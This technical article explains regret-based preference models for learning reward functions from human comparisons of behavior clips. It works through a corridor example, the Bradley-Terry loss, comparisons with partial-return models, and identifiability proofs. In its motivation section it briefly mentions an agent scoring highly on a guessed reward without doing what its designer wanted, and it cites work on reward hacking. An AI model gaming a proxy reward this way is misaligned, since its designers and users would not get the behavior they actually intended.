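# Regret-based preference models in reward learning

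## How rewards are learned from comparisons of behavior

Regret-based preference models are formulas that predict which of two short clips of behavior a person will judge better. They belong to reward learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program infers from human judgments what goal an agent, such as a robot or game-playing program, should pursue. Since 2017, most work in reward learning has assumed that people prefer the clip in which the agent collected more reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed instead that people prefer the clip in which the agent's decisions came closer to the best possible ones. They call the shortfall regret.

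### A corridor with a goal

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process. One example is a corridor of six cells in a row, with a goal at the right-hand end. The cells are numbered by their distance from the goal, so cell 1 is next to it and cell 6 is against the left-hand wall. Each cell is a state, a situation the agent can be in. In each state the agent has two actions, left and right. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. Moves in this corridor are deterministic, so a step right from cell 3 always leads to cell 2, and a step left in cell 6 always leaves the agent where it was. On a slippery floor, the same step might work only nine times in ten. The reward function assigns a number to each transition. Here that number is always −1, so taking longer to reach the goal lowers the total reward. The episode ends at the goal,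 and no reward follows.

A distribution over starting cells and a discount factor γ complete the definition. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t. With γ at 0.9, the penalties for three steps to the goal would add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 instead of 3. Knox and colleagues leave rewards undiscounted (γ = 1) unless they state otherwise, and the sums below do the same. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state sufficiently summarizes the past, so how the agent got to cell 3 doesn't affect what happens next.

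A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the return is the sum of rewards from some moment to the end of the episode. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected return. In a corridor, a policy of tossing a coin to choose each step takes 30 steps on average to reach the goal from cell 3, for an expected return of −30, while a policy of always stepping right has a return of −3.

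The value of a state s under a policy π, V^π(s), is the expected return from s when the agent follows π. The action value, Q^π(s,a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows π. The advantage is the difference between them, A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates these with chess, where V is the value of a position under a fixed way of playing, Q is the value of the position together with the next move, and the advantage is how much that move gains over the player's usual play.

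An asterisk replaces π when the policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher value in any state. In the corridor, the optimal policy is to step right everywhere, and the optimal values can be found by counting back from the goal. Cell 1 is one step from the goal, so V*(1) = −1. From cell 2, the agent receives a reward of −1 and arrives in cell 1, so V*(2) = −1 + V*(1) = −2. In general, V* is minus the cell's number. If the agent steps left from cell 3, it receives a reward of −1 and lands in cell 4, where V*(4) = −4, so Q*(3, left) = −5. Since V*(3) = −3, the optimal advantage A*(3, left) is −2, which reflects the wasted step and the step needed to undo it.

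| Cell | V* | Q*, right | Q*, left | A*, right | A*, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | −3 | −5 | 0 | −2 |
| 6 | −6 | −6 | −7 | 0 | −1 |

In cell 6, a step left reduces expected return by only 1, because the wall keeps the agent in place. No entry for A* is positive, and none could be in any task, because V* already assumes the best action. An optimal action has an advantage of zero, and any other action has a negative advantage equal in size to the expected return it loses.

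### From clips to a loss function

The designer of a simple environment such as a corridor can write down its reward function, but for many tasks nobody knows how to do this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and an agent may score highly on a simple guess at that function without doing what its designer wanted. The robot could learn from demonstrations instead, but only if a person can perform the task, which is hard when the robot has many joints and a body very different from ours. People can often recognize good behavior even when they could neither specify nor perform it. Christiano and colleagues also found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

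Raters compare segments, which are short stretches of an agent's behavior. A segment consists of a first state, an action, the state that followed, and so on, so a segment of length two contains two actions and three states. It doesn't include rewards, because the method has to learn those. Christiano and colleagues showed their raters pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and contractors took an average of three to five seconds per pair. The two clips usually began in different states, which the team acknowledged makes the answers harder to interpret.

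For each pair of segments, the rater picks one, declares a tie or is unable to compare them. The dataset stores the two segments, σ₁ and σ₂, with a label μ = (μ₁, μ₂), which is (1, 0) if the rater preferred σ₁, (0, 1) if the rater preferred σ₂ and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. It excludes pairs the rater could not compare.

People are not perfectly consistent, so the method needs a rule that turns some score for each segment into a probability of choice. Nearly everyone uses the same one. If f(σ) is the score of a segment, the probability that a rater prefers σ₁ is

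P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp f(σ₁) / [exp f(σ₁) + exp f(σ₂)].

Dividing top and bottom by exp f(σ₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp[f(σ₂) − f(σ₁)]), which is the logistic function of f(σ₁) − f(σ₂), so only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Statisticians call this rule the Bradley-Terry model, psychologists and economists call it the Luce-Shepard choice rule, and physicists would recognize it as a Boltzmann distribution. Christiano and colleagues compared it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Multiplying every score by ten makes the simulated rater almost infallible, so the scale of the scores also reflects how noisy the rater is. The rule also implies that a rater almost never makes mistakes when the gap is large.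 Real raters sometimes press the wrong key whatever the gap, so the 2017 system assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

Learning then means searching for the reward function, written r̂, under which the recorded labels were most probable. The usual way is to minimize the cross-entropy loss, a sum over all pairs in the dataset:

loss(r̂) = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁ | r̂) ].

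For a pair in which the rater chose σ₁, the second term is zero and the loss is −log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂). If r̂ implies a probability of 0.88 for that choice, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss, while a probability of 0.12 adds 2.13. A candidate reward function that gives even odds on every pair has an average loss of 0.69.

The loss depends on the reward function r̂ only through P, and P depends on r̂ only through the score f, but nothing so far has specified how f follows from r̂. Knox and colleagues call the loss "under-specified" for this reason. The missing part is a preference model, a formula giving the probability that a rater with a given reward function prefers one segment to another. In a follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) wrote the general case as the logistic function of Σg(σ₁) − Σg(σ₂),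 where g is a quantity attached to each transition, left unspecified, and the sums run over the two segments. Without a choice of g, the labels do not single out any reward function.

### Partial return, the usual choice

Christiano and colleagues let g be the reward itself. The score of a segment is then its partial return, the sum of the rewards collected within it, and the preference model becomes

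P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) = logistic(Σ r̂ over σ₁ − Σ r̂ over σ₂).

Scoring a clip by the sum of its rewards is convenient because a neural network can assign a number to each step and the program can add them up, without anyone working out what an optimal agent would have done. In the 2017 system, the agent trained on the current reward estimate while the program sent pairs of clips from that training to a rater and kept refitting the reward network to the growing set of labels. With about 700 comparisons per task, agents in eight simulated robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. About 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, though the agents learned a good deal in most of them.

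The formula spread from there to language models, where the "segments" are usually whole responses to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents a Bradley-Terry model with a learned score for each response as the canonical way to build a reward model. Robotics has kept the original version. For example, *PrefO2O* (October 2026) sums a learned reward over each segment, applies the Bradley-Terry rule and minimizes cross-entropy. In *SP3O* (2026), Assmus, Zhang and Ying observe that most of the literature assumes partial return, though they propose an alternative.

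Suppose two segments in the corridor both begin in cell 3. In one, the agent steps right twice and ends in cell 1, one step from the goal. In the other, it steps left twice and ends in cell 5. Each step has a reward of −1, so both segments have a partial return of −2, and the partial-return model gives each a probability of one half of being preferred. Few people would be indifferent between them. Knox and colleagues open their 2022 paper with a similar example and guess that their readers will prefer the segment in which the agent moves toward the goal. Assmus and colleagues say that in goal-reaching tasks generally, an evaluator would favor the agent that is getting closer to the goal, even if the average distance to the goal is the same in both clips.

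Suppose raters always choose the segment that moves toward the goal. Under the partial-return model, the true reward of −1 per step predicts their choice between these two segments no better than guessing, with a loss of 0.69. With a false reward of 0 for each step right and −2 for each step left, the partial returns become 0 and −4, the predicted probability of the raters' choice rises to 0.98, and the loss falls to 0.02. A program that minimizes the loss will therefore choose the false reward function over the true one, even though the raters had the true one in mind. In this corridor, the false reward happens to produce the right behavior.

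This matters when every step earns the same reward until the end, as in the corridor and races against the clock, or when nothing is scored for long stretches, as in chess, go and soccer. Other tasks reward progress as it happens. One of the 2017 robots had to run to the right as fast as possible. A clip of good running contains more reward than a clip of bad running, so partial return distinguishes them. The true rewards in all eight robotics tasks depended on distances, positions and velocities, which may be part of why the simple formula worked so well.

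Raters' choices also depend on their instructions. The instructions to the 2017 contractors included "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Contractors judging Atari clips were also told not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. Raters who followed these instructions would behave much as the partial-return model assumes. Even so, in the driving game Enduro, raters tended to give credit for any progress toward passing another car. Christiano and colleagues thought this was why the agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the game's own reward, but they offered that explanation after the fact and for only one game. Knox and colleagues later tested directly whether preferences depend on more than partial return. They found that among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people's choices still varied with the values of the states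 where the segments began and ended. Partly because of that work, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids partial return even for simulating human labels.

If raters are not adding up reward, the logistic rule could use several other scores. One is regret, the negated sum of the optimal advantages of a segment's actions. Another is the bootstrapped return in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), which adds the rater's own estimate of the end state's value to the partial return. For the two segments from cell 3, both scores give a probability of 0.98 that the rater prefers the agent that approaches the goal. The scores can disagree when the segments start in different cells. Suppose one agent walks from cell 6 to cell 4 and another retreats from cell 1 to cell 3, so that their partial returns are again equal. The second agent ends closer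 to the goal, so bootstrapped return gives it a probability of 0.73 if the rater's estimates are accurate. Regret instead gives the first agent 0.98, because the second made two bad moves and the first made none. The clips, the true reward function and the logistic rule are the same for every score, so the remaining question is which quantity raters are reporting when they pick a clip.

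## The regret model and what it predicts

A segment's regret is the expected return that the agent gave up by acting as it did. The definition is simplest when every action has a certain result, as in the corridor. Suppose the agent is in state s, takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Before it acted, the best return it could get was V*(s). Once it has acted, the best total still within reach is r + V*(s′). Knox and colleagues define the deterministic regret of the transition as the difference:

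regret_d(s, a, s′) = V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)].

The best return from cell 3 is −3. After a step left, the best return is −1 + (−4) = −5, so the regret is 2. After a step right, it is −1 + (−2) = −3, so the regret is 0.

### From one step to a whole clip

The regret of a segment is the sum of the regrets of its transitions. For two steps, through states s₀, s₁ and s₂, that is

[V*(s₀) − r₀ − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − r₁ − V*(s₂)].

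V*(s₁) appears once with each sign, so it cancels. In a longer segment every intermediate value cancels in the same way, which mathematicians call a telescoping sum. For n steps this leaves

regret_d(σ) = V*(s₀) − [Σr + V*(sₙ)],

where Σr is the partial return. So deterministic regret contains partial return, along with the values of the states where the segment starts and ends. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, put these quantities into plain words for their raters. V*(s₀) became the "best possible score from start", the bracket became the "best possible score given your moves", and the difference became the "opportunity cost".

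Take again the two segments that start in cell 3, both with a partial return of −2. The one that moves toward the goal ends in cell 1, so its regret is −3 − [−2 + (−1)] = 0. The one that moves away ends in cell 5, so its regret is −3 − [−2 + (−5)] = 4. Less regret is better, so the regret model applies the logistic rule to negated regret:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁)).

Under the regret model, the segment that approaches the goal is preferred with probability logistic(4), or 0.98, compared with 0.5 under partial return. If both segments start in cell 5 instead, the second step to the left runs into the wall and adds 1 to the regret instead of 2. The regret of moving away is therefore 3, and the probability drops to 0.95.

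From such choices, a partial-return program would learn a false reward that matches the optimal advantages of the two actions, 0 and −2, everywhere except against the wall. The regret model predicts the same choices from the true reward of −1 per step, because it computes the advantages itself. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues connected this to reward shaping, a way of adding hints to a reward function without changing which policies are optimal. Using A* as the reward is the same as shaping the true reward with V*, which puts all the information the agent needs about the future into its immediate reward.

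The two models can also disagree. Knox and colleagues describe a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one clip, the car heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash and its penalty. In the other, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape, which reduces its reward. The first clip has the higher partial return. If the escape was the best the driver could do, the second clip has zero regret, and the regret model favors it.

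### Taking out luck

When transitions are random, deterministic regret depends on the agent's luck as well as its choice. Knox and colleagues show this with an example in which the agent chooses once, and then the episode ends. A safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky action yields +11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action has an expected return of 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5, so it is optimal and V* at the start is 0.5. Yet if the agent takes the risk and loses, its deterministic regret is 0.5 − (−10) = 10.5, far more than the 0.5 for the safe action, even though the risky action was the better choice.

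To repair this, Knox and colleagues measure the luck in each transition and add it back. Luck is the difference between how the action turned out and how it could have been expected to turn out, [r + V*(s′)] − Q*(s,a). Adding it to deterministic regret removes the outcome altogether:

V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)] + [r + V*(s′)] − Q*(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a) = −A*(s,a).

The regret of a segment is therefore

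regret(σ) = −Σ A*(sₜ, aₜ),

with the sum running over its actions. An optimal segment always has zero regret and any other segment has positive regret, however the dice fall. With deterministic transitions the luck term is zero and the two definitions coincide. With random ones, the intermediate values no longer cancel, so the score depends on every state and action along the way. Later papers often drop the minus sign. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), for example, states the model in terms of the optimal advantage function, and Assmus and colleagues call the sum cumulative advantage.

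The gamble has three possible clips:

| Clip | Partial return | Deterministic regret | Luck | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Risky, wins | 11 | −10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Risky, loses | −10 | 10.5 | −10.5 | 0 |

Partial return and deterministic regret both rank the win first, the safe choice second and the loss last. Under the regret model, a rater prefers either risky clip to the safe one with a probability of 0.62, even the clip in which the agent loses 10. If the prize were 9 instead of 11, the risky action would have an expected return of −0.5, and the rater would prefer the safe clip to either risky one with the same probability. Partial return and deterministic regret would still rank the three clips in the same order.

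Discounting adds a weight to each term. If t counts steps from the start of the segment, then

regret(σ) = −Σ γᵗ A*(sₜ, aₜ),

and for deterministic transitions

regret_d(σ) = V*(s₀) − [Σ γᵗrₜ + γⁿV*(sₙ)],

where V* and A* are now discounted too. With γ at 0.9, moving two steps away from the goal from cell 3 has a regret of 2.51 instead of 4, and the preference for approaching the goal weakens from 0.98 to 0.92. Knox and colleagues suspect that learning works best when the program uses the rater's own discount factor. The program can't observe that number, and it may not exist. Research in psychology and economics has found that people don't usually discount by a constant factor per step, and one popular alternative, hyperbolic discounting, has a discount rate that falls with delay. Knox and colleagues call their advice on the matter speculative.

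### Judging decisions or judging outcomes

In the gamble, the regret model predicts that a rater who sees one clip of the risk paying off and one of it failing will be indifferent between them, because the agent made the same choice in both. That makes sense if the rater is grading the agent's judgment, but a rater asked only which clip they like better would surely pick the win.

Knox and colleagues suspect that people can express either kind of preference, depending on their training and on how the interface puts the question. For raters who judge by results, they observe, deterministic regret looks like the better model, because it leaves luck in and still counts the start and end states. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues turned this into a separate preference model. Their score is the negative of deterministic regret, which they call the change in expected return:

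Δ(σ) = [Σr + V*(sₙ)] − V*(s₀).

The 2022 experiments with human raters had used only deterministic transitions, where this score and negated regret are equal, so their results could not distinguish the two models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore built a grid world with tunnels. A vehicle that enters one comes out of another, chosen at random, without penalty. Entering a tunnel is a good choice far from the goal but a bad one close to it, because the vehicle will probably end up farther away. If a vehicle near the goal enters a tunnel and happens to come out even nearer, its expected return goes up, so the clip is favored under the change-in-expected-return model, even though the move is a mistake under the regret model.

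To encourage one kind of judgment or the other, the team asked some raters "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and others "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They also suggest collecting both kinds of preference. Judgments of outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, judgments of decisions show that buying the ticket was a bad idea, and neither fact follows from the other. A preference between outcomes ranks them but doesn't show how much better one is, and whether a risk is worth taking depends on that difference.

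Even a rater who judges decisions may not value a risk by its average outcome, as V* and Q* do. If losses count double for this person, the risky action is worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 20 = −4.5, and the safe action is the better decision. A program that assumes the rater goes by expected return would have to account for that choice by changing the rewards, perhaps by setting the prize too low. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) reports a similar problem with simulated raters who followed cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioral economics in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities. In new scenes, a learner that assumed expected utility chose worse actions than one that modeled the raters' attitude to risk. When the raters did follow expected utility, the expected-utility learner did better. The study did not test the regret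 model, but that model also relies on expected values, so it would be open to the same error.

### When regret and partial return agree

The regret and partial return models predict the same preferences when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The start value V*(s₀) is then the same for both segments, and their end values are both zero because no reward follows the end of an episode. The segments' regrets therefore differ only if their partial returns differ, and by the same amount.

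In the corridor, an agent that walks straight from cell 3 to the goal has a return of −3 and a regret of 0. An agent that first takes one step left needs five steps, so it has a return of −5 and a regret of 2. The first agent can wait at the goal for a reward of 0, so that both clips are equally long. The clips differ by 2 in both return and regret, so both models give the direct route a 0.88 probability of being preferred.

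The two models no longer agree when the start states differ. An agent that walks straight from cell 6 to the goal has a return of −6, so the partial return model predicts a preference for the agent that started in cell 3 and wasted steps, with a probability of 0.73. The regret model predicts a preference for the agent from cell 6, which made no mistakes, with a probability of 0.88. The models also disagree when transitions are random. The clips in the gamble all start in the same state and run to the end, but the two models rank them differently.

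*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses this special case. It compares whole trajectories instead of short segments, so that its tests measure how well a method repairs a faulty reward function and not how well it copes with a wrong preference model. But a label on a long trajectory gives less information about which step was good or bad.

If two segments share a start state but stop partway through the episode, only the start value cancels. With deterministic transitions, comparing their regret then amounts to comparing partial return plus the value of the end state. Knox and colleagues considered using that sum to score all pairs, because raters might ignore where a segment began. They also wrote a more general formula that weights the start value, partial return and end value separately. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give the partial-return model, weights of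 −1, 1 and 1 give the deterministic regret model, and weights of 0, 1 and 1 give the version that ignores the start. Fitting the weights to real preferences is one way to learn which of these quantities people consider. Bootstrapped return resembles the version that ignores the start, except that the rater may be wrong about the end value.

### What the model assumes about raters

Knox and colleagues name three assumptions behind the regret model, including the logistic rule, which the partial-return model also uses. Under that rule, a segment with zero regret should be exactly as easy to tell from one with a regret of 2 as a segment with a regret of 100 is from one with 102. That seems doubtful for real people, but the idea of regret doesn't depend on the logistic rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested a noiseless version, in which the rater always picks the segment with less regret.

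The most criticized assumption is that raters can recognize optimal behavior. Knox and colleagues concede that this is less true of raters with less expertise. A beginner watching a chess player give up a queen to force checkmate five moves later may well think the move is a blunder. The regret model calculates regret from optimal values, so it predicts that the beginner will approve. If the beginner disapproves, a program that uses the model will infer that the beginner doesn't much want checkmate.

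In *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, a talk about this research, Knox defends the assumption by comparing it to one often made in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. There, the demonstrator is often assumed to act optimally apart from random errors. Recognizing good behavior may be easier than performing the task, but the logistic formula also requires raters to respond to how much each action loses, even in clips where every action is a mistake.

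Assmus and colleagues state the main assumption more strongly, saying that raters must know the advantage function or be able to estimate it. Their own model sits between partial return and regret. It includes a version of the Q function because, they argue, a person watching a segment can predict what the agent will do next without knowing what a perfect agent would do. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite side, arguing that human feedback is naturally "prospective and counterfactual", so that a person who compares two responses from a language model is implicitly measuring them against a better one they can imagine. This is an argument from plausibility, and the better response a person imagines may not be the optimal one.

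When two clips start in the same state, the rater's estimate of that state's value cancels out of the comparison, so an error in it does no harm. Errors in the estimated values of the end states don't cancel, so they can distort the rater's preference.

The remaining assumption is that raters prefer good decisions to lucky outcomes. This matters only when transitions are random, and in that case the wording of the question put to raters may help. Researchers usually ask people to compare clips because nobody has worked out the best behavior, so a rater's ignorance of optimal play is harder to fix.

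### An earlier idea: feedback as advantage

The idea that people judge actions by their advantage predates the regret model. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) studied trainers who praise or scold an agent after each action. Earlier methods assumed that feedback on an action depends only on the behavior the trainer wants to teach. One was TAMER, developed by Knox and Peter Stone, who later worked together on the regret model. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that feedback also depends on how well the learner has been doing.

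They tested this with a virtual dog on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants had to train the dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones, and rated each step from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). In the first two episodes, each participant saw either a bad dog that walked straight through the green cells, an "alright" dog that took a detour around them, or a good dog that took the best path. In the third episode, every dog took the detour. Participants who had seen the bad dog rated the first step of this detour 9.8 on average, while those who had seen the alright dog rated the same step −18.3 and those who had seen the good dog rated it −10.8.

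MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the advantage function is a good model of human feedback, by which they meant A^π, the advantage over the learner's current policy π, rather than A*. In the corridor, a learner that tosses a coin at each step needs an expected 22 steps to reach the goal from cell 2, 30 from cell 3 and 36 from cell 4. A step right from cell 3 therefore has an advantage of −1 − 22 + 30 = 7, and a step left has an advantage of −7. For a learner that always steps right, a step right has an advantage of 0. The optimal advantages are 0 for a step right and −2 for a step left whatever the learner's policy, so a trainer who followed A* would never give positive feedback.

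Feedback that follows A^π matches several habits of good animal trainers. Praise fades as the learner masters an action, bigger improvements get bigger rewards, and a mediocre action can get praise at first and a scolding later, once the learner can do better. The team's algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the trainer's feedback in place of the advantage estimate in a standard reinforcement learning method. One of the researchers used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviors in under two minutes each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) made the same substitution in a later version of the algorithm, with feedback limited to −1, 0 and 1. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proved that a variant called E-COACH converges when the feedback equals A^π.

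The dog experiment doesn't fit A^π perfectly, though. Under A^π, participants who had watched the alright dog take the detour twice should have been neutral when it did so again, because an action the learner always takes has zero advantage over its usual behavior. They punished it instead, as if they were comparing it with the best path. But the praise that followed the bad dog can't come from A*, which is never positive, so trainers seem to have used more than one standard. Rating a learner during training also differs from comparing two finished clips, so the experiment doesn't show which baseline raters use when they compare clips.

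### Other meanings of regret

"Regret" has other meanings, some of which appear in the same literature. In the study of learning algorithms, it usually means the total return a learner loses during training, compared with the best policy in hindsight. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses this meaning to infer what an agent wants while the agent is still learning. One of its models assumes a "no-regret" learner, whose average regret per step shrinks toward zero over time. An agent that stops taking needless detours after its hundredth trip down the corridor meets this standard, however bad those hundred trips were, but an agent that takes one detour on every trip never does. By contrast, a rater who compares two clips under the regret preference model considers only the few actions shown.

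In economics, regret is a feeling. *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, one of the founding papers of regret theory, describes it as the sense of loss a person has on learning that another option would have turned out better. The paper suggests that people may give up some money to avoid this feeling, which would explain some choices that expected utility theory does not. Someone who takes the gamble above and loses 10 has reason to feel this regret, since the safe option would have avoided that loss, but the preference model assigns the choice zero regret.

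In robotics, *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) uses "regret" in yet another sense. It defines the regret of a path as its cost to the user divided by the cost of the path that suits the user best. If a robot has learned a path that costs the user 12 when the best one costs 10, the regret is 1.2, and the best path has a regret of 1. To decide which two paths to show next, the program searches the paths that fit the user's answers so far for the pair where mistaking one for the other would cause the most regret. It does not use regret to predict the user's answer. The user in the model tends to choose the path with the lower total cost, which is close to the partial-return assumption.

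## Proofs about what unlimited comparisons reveal

A program that learns a reward function from a few hundred comparisons may get it wrong because it has too few. More comparisons would fix that, unless two reward functions that call for different behavior would lead a rater to give exactly the same answers. In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues proved that this can happen with raters who follow partial return but never with raters who follow the regret model. The proofs assume raters who follow one model exactly, so they don't show which model better describes people.

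### The definition of identifiability

Knox and colleagues define identifiability using an imaginary rater with a reward function r and a discount factor γ, in a task with known states, actions and transitions. The rater compares every possible pair of n-step segments infinitely many times, for a fixed n, and each answer is a random draw from the preference model. A program that is given the transitions but not r or γ then searches all reward functions and discount factors for the pair (r̂, γ̂) with the lowest cross-entropy loss, using the same preference model as the rater. The preference model is identifiable if every (r̂, γ̂) with the lowest loss has the same set of optimal policies as (r, γ), whatever the task, the segment length and the rater's r and γ.

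This definition is strict in that a single task in which the program could go wrong makes a model unidentifiable. But the program only has to find the right behavior, not the right reward. If the rater's reward in the corridor is −1 per step, a program that infers −5 per step has succeeded, since the best policy is to step right in both cases. The definition also ignores how hard it is to carry out the search and learn the transition function.

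Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat the problem more generally. They group all the reward functions that would produce the same data, then ask whether the differences within a group matter for a given use. Knox and colleagues consider only one use, which is finding the optimal policies of the same task. Other uses, such as deploying a robot in a different building, may require more informative data.

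### The proof for regret

The theorem covers any rule under which the rater prefers the segment with less regret more than half the time and chooses each segment equally often when their regret is equal. This includes the logistic rule and the rule under which the rater never makes a mistake.

1. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability for each pair equals the rate at which the rater chose. The rater's own r and γ predict those rates exactly, so any other (r̂, γ̂) with an equally low loss must predict them too.
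2. A rate above one half shows which of two segments has less regret. The learned reward therefore ranks all segments in the same order as the true one.
3. Regret is never below zero, and it equals zero only if every action in the segment is optimal. Every state has at least one optimal action, so such segments exist at any length, and they share the top of the ranking.
4. Every optimal action occurs in some top-ranked segment, namely one that starts in its state, takes the action and continues optimally. No other action occurs in one. The top of the ranking therefore gives a complete list of the optimal actions in every state, and this list determines the optimal policies.

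The corridor has twelve one-step segments, two for each cell. The six steps to the right have zero regret and tie for first. The step left against the wall comes next, with a regret of 1, and the other five steps left tie for last, with a regret of 2. Anyone who sees this ranking can identify the best policy without knowing that each step has a reward of -1 or that the agent is trying to reach a goal.

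The proof uses only the order of the segments, so it holds whether the rater gets a given pair right 51% of the time or always, as long as the program assumes the same rule the rater follows. Ties also carry information, which Knox and colleagues contrast with inverse reinforcement learning from an expert's demonstrations. An expert who turns left at a junction shows that left is a good choice, but not whether right would have been equally good. A rater who splits evenly between the two shows that they are equally good.

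The requirement that every pair appear matters because, if no clip ever showed the agent in cell 6, the comparisons would contain no direct evidence about what to do there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the more general point that comparisons identify differences in reward only among the behaviors that the data cover.

### A prize of 11 or a prize of 9

Partial return fails the definition if raters make no mistakes. The gamble described earlier offers a choice between a safe 0 and an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, yet a rater who goes by partial return and never errs ranks the three clips in the same order either way. The program therefore receives identical data from two raters who would want it to act differently, and it cannot distinguish them however much of this data it collects.

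Under regret, changing the prize reverses the preference between the safe clip and the risky ones, so the two raters answer differently. Deterministic regret fails here in the same way as partial return.

Knox and colleagues explain the difference with von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theory. A ranking of outcomes gives only an *ordinal* utility function, while choices between lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) give a *cardinal* one, which also measures the gaps in utility between outcomes. A rater who judges the risky action by its expected return is judging a lottery, even though the clip shows only one result.

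Skalse and colleagues reached a matching conclusion, proving that in some tasks error-free comparisons of partial return determine only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero. They also found that raters' choices between lotteries over whole trajectories provide enough information to find the optimal policies. Knox and colleagues object that this changes the learning problem, because raters then compare two distributions instead of two clips.

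Knox and colleagues give a second counterexample, which shows that the problem can arise even when every action is deterministic. An agent can quit at once or leave by a two-step route. Suppose quitting has a reward of −10 and every other move has a reward of −4. The route then has a total reward of −8 and is the better choice. If every other move has a reward of −6 instead, the route's total is −12 and quitting is better. A rater who compares one-step clips by partial return prefers any step along the route to quitting in both cases, because −4 and −6 are both better than −10. A one-step clip is too short to show the route's total reward. Longer clips don't solve this, because for any fixed clip length there is a similar task with a route one step longer.

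The regret model works without longer clips because the optimal values already include what happens after the clip ends. With −4 per step, quitting has a regret of 2 and the first step of the route has a regret of 0. With −6 per step, the two regrets are swapped.

### What a rater's mistakes reveal

Both counterexamples disappear if the rater follows partial return with logistic errors. The chance of a mistake then depends on the gap between two scores, so the gap can be calculated from the rate of mistakes. The rater picks the safe clip over the winning one about once in 60,000 times with a prize of 11, and about once in 8,000 times with a prize of 9. In either case, the rater picks the losing clip over the safe one about once in 22,000 times. A program with unlimited data could therefore work out whether the prize exceeds the loss by checking which mistake is rarer.

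A less reliable rater would be easier to learn from. If all rewards were a tenth as large relative to the noise, the rater would pick the safe clip over the winning one 25% of the time when the prize was the better one and 29% of the time when it was the worse one. Skalse and colleagues also point out that noisy comparisons can contain strictly more information about the reward than perfect ones.

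It is a fragile source of information, though. They warn that such results depend "very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise" as well as on infinite data. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the two rates of choosing the safe clip over the win become 5.0015% and 5.0111%, so the program has to tell a good bet from a bad one by a difference of about 0.01 percentage points.

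Knox and colleagues call reliance on noise of one exact shape an "undesirable crutch", since the noise usually represents human error. They also argue that error-free preferences are possible, if rare, and that studying them shows what a program can learn when the rater makes few mistakes. These are reasonable arguments for caring about the theorem, but no real rater is free of error. The failure is therefore best read as a warning that learning with partial return depends on the size and shape of people's mistakes, while learning with regret needs only the direction of their preferences.

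### A constant added to every reward

The next failure doesn't depend on noise. Adding 2 to the corridor's reward of −1 per step makes every step earn +1. This reverses the best policy, because the agent now does better the longer it stays away from the goal. But a partial-return rater's answers don't change. Both segments in a pair have the same length, n, so the addition raises both scores by 2n and keeps the difference between them the same. Logistic errors can't reveal the change either, because they depend only on that difference.

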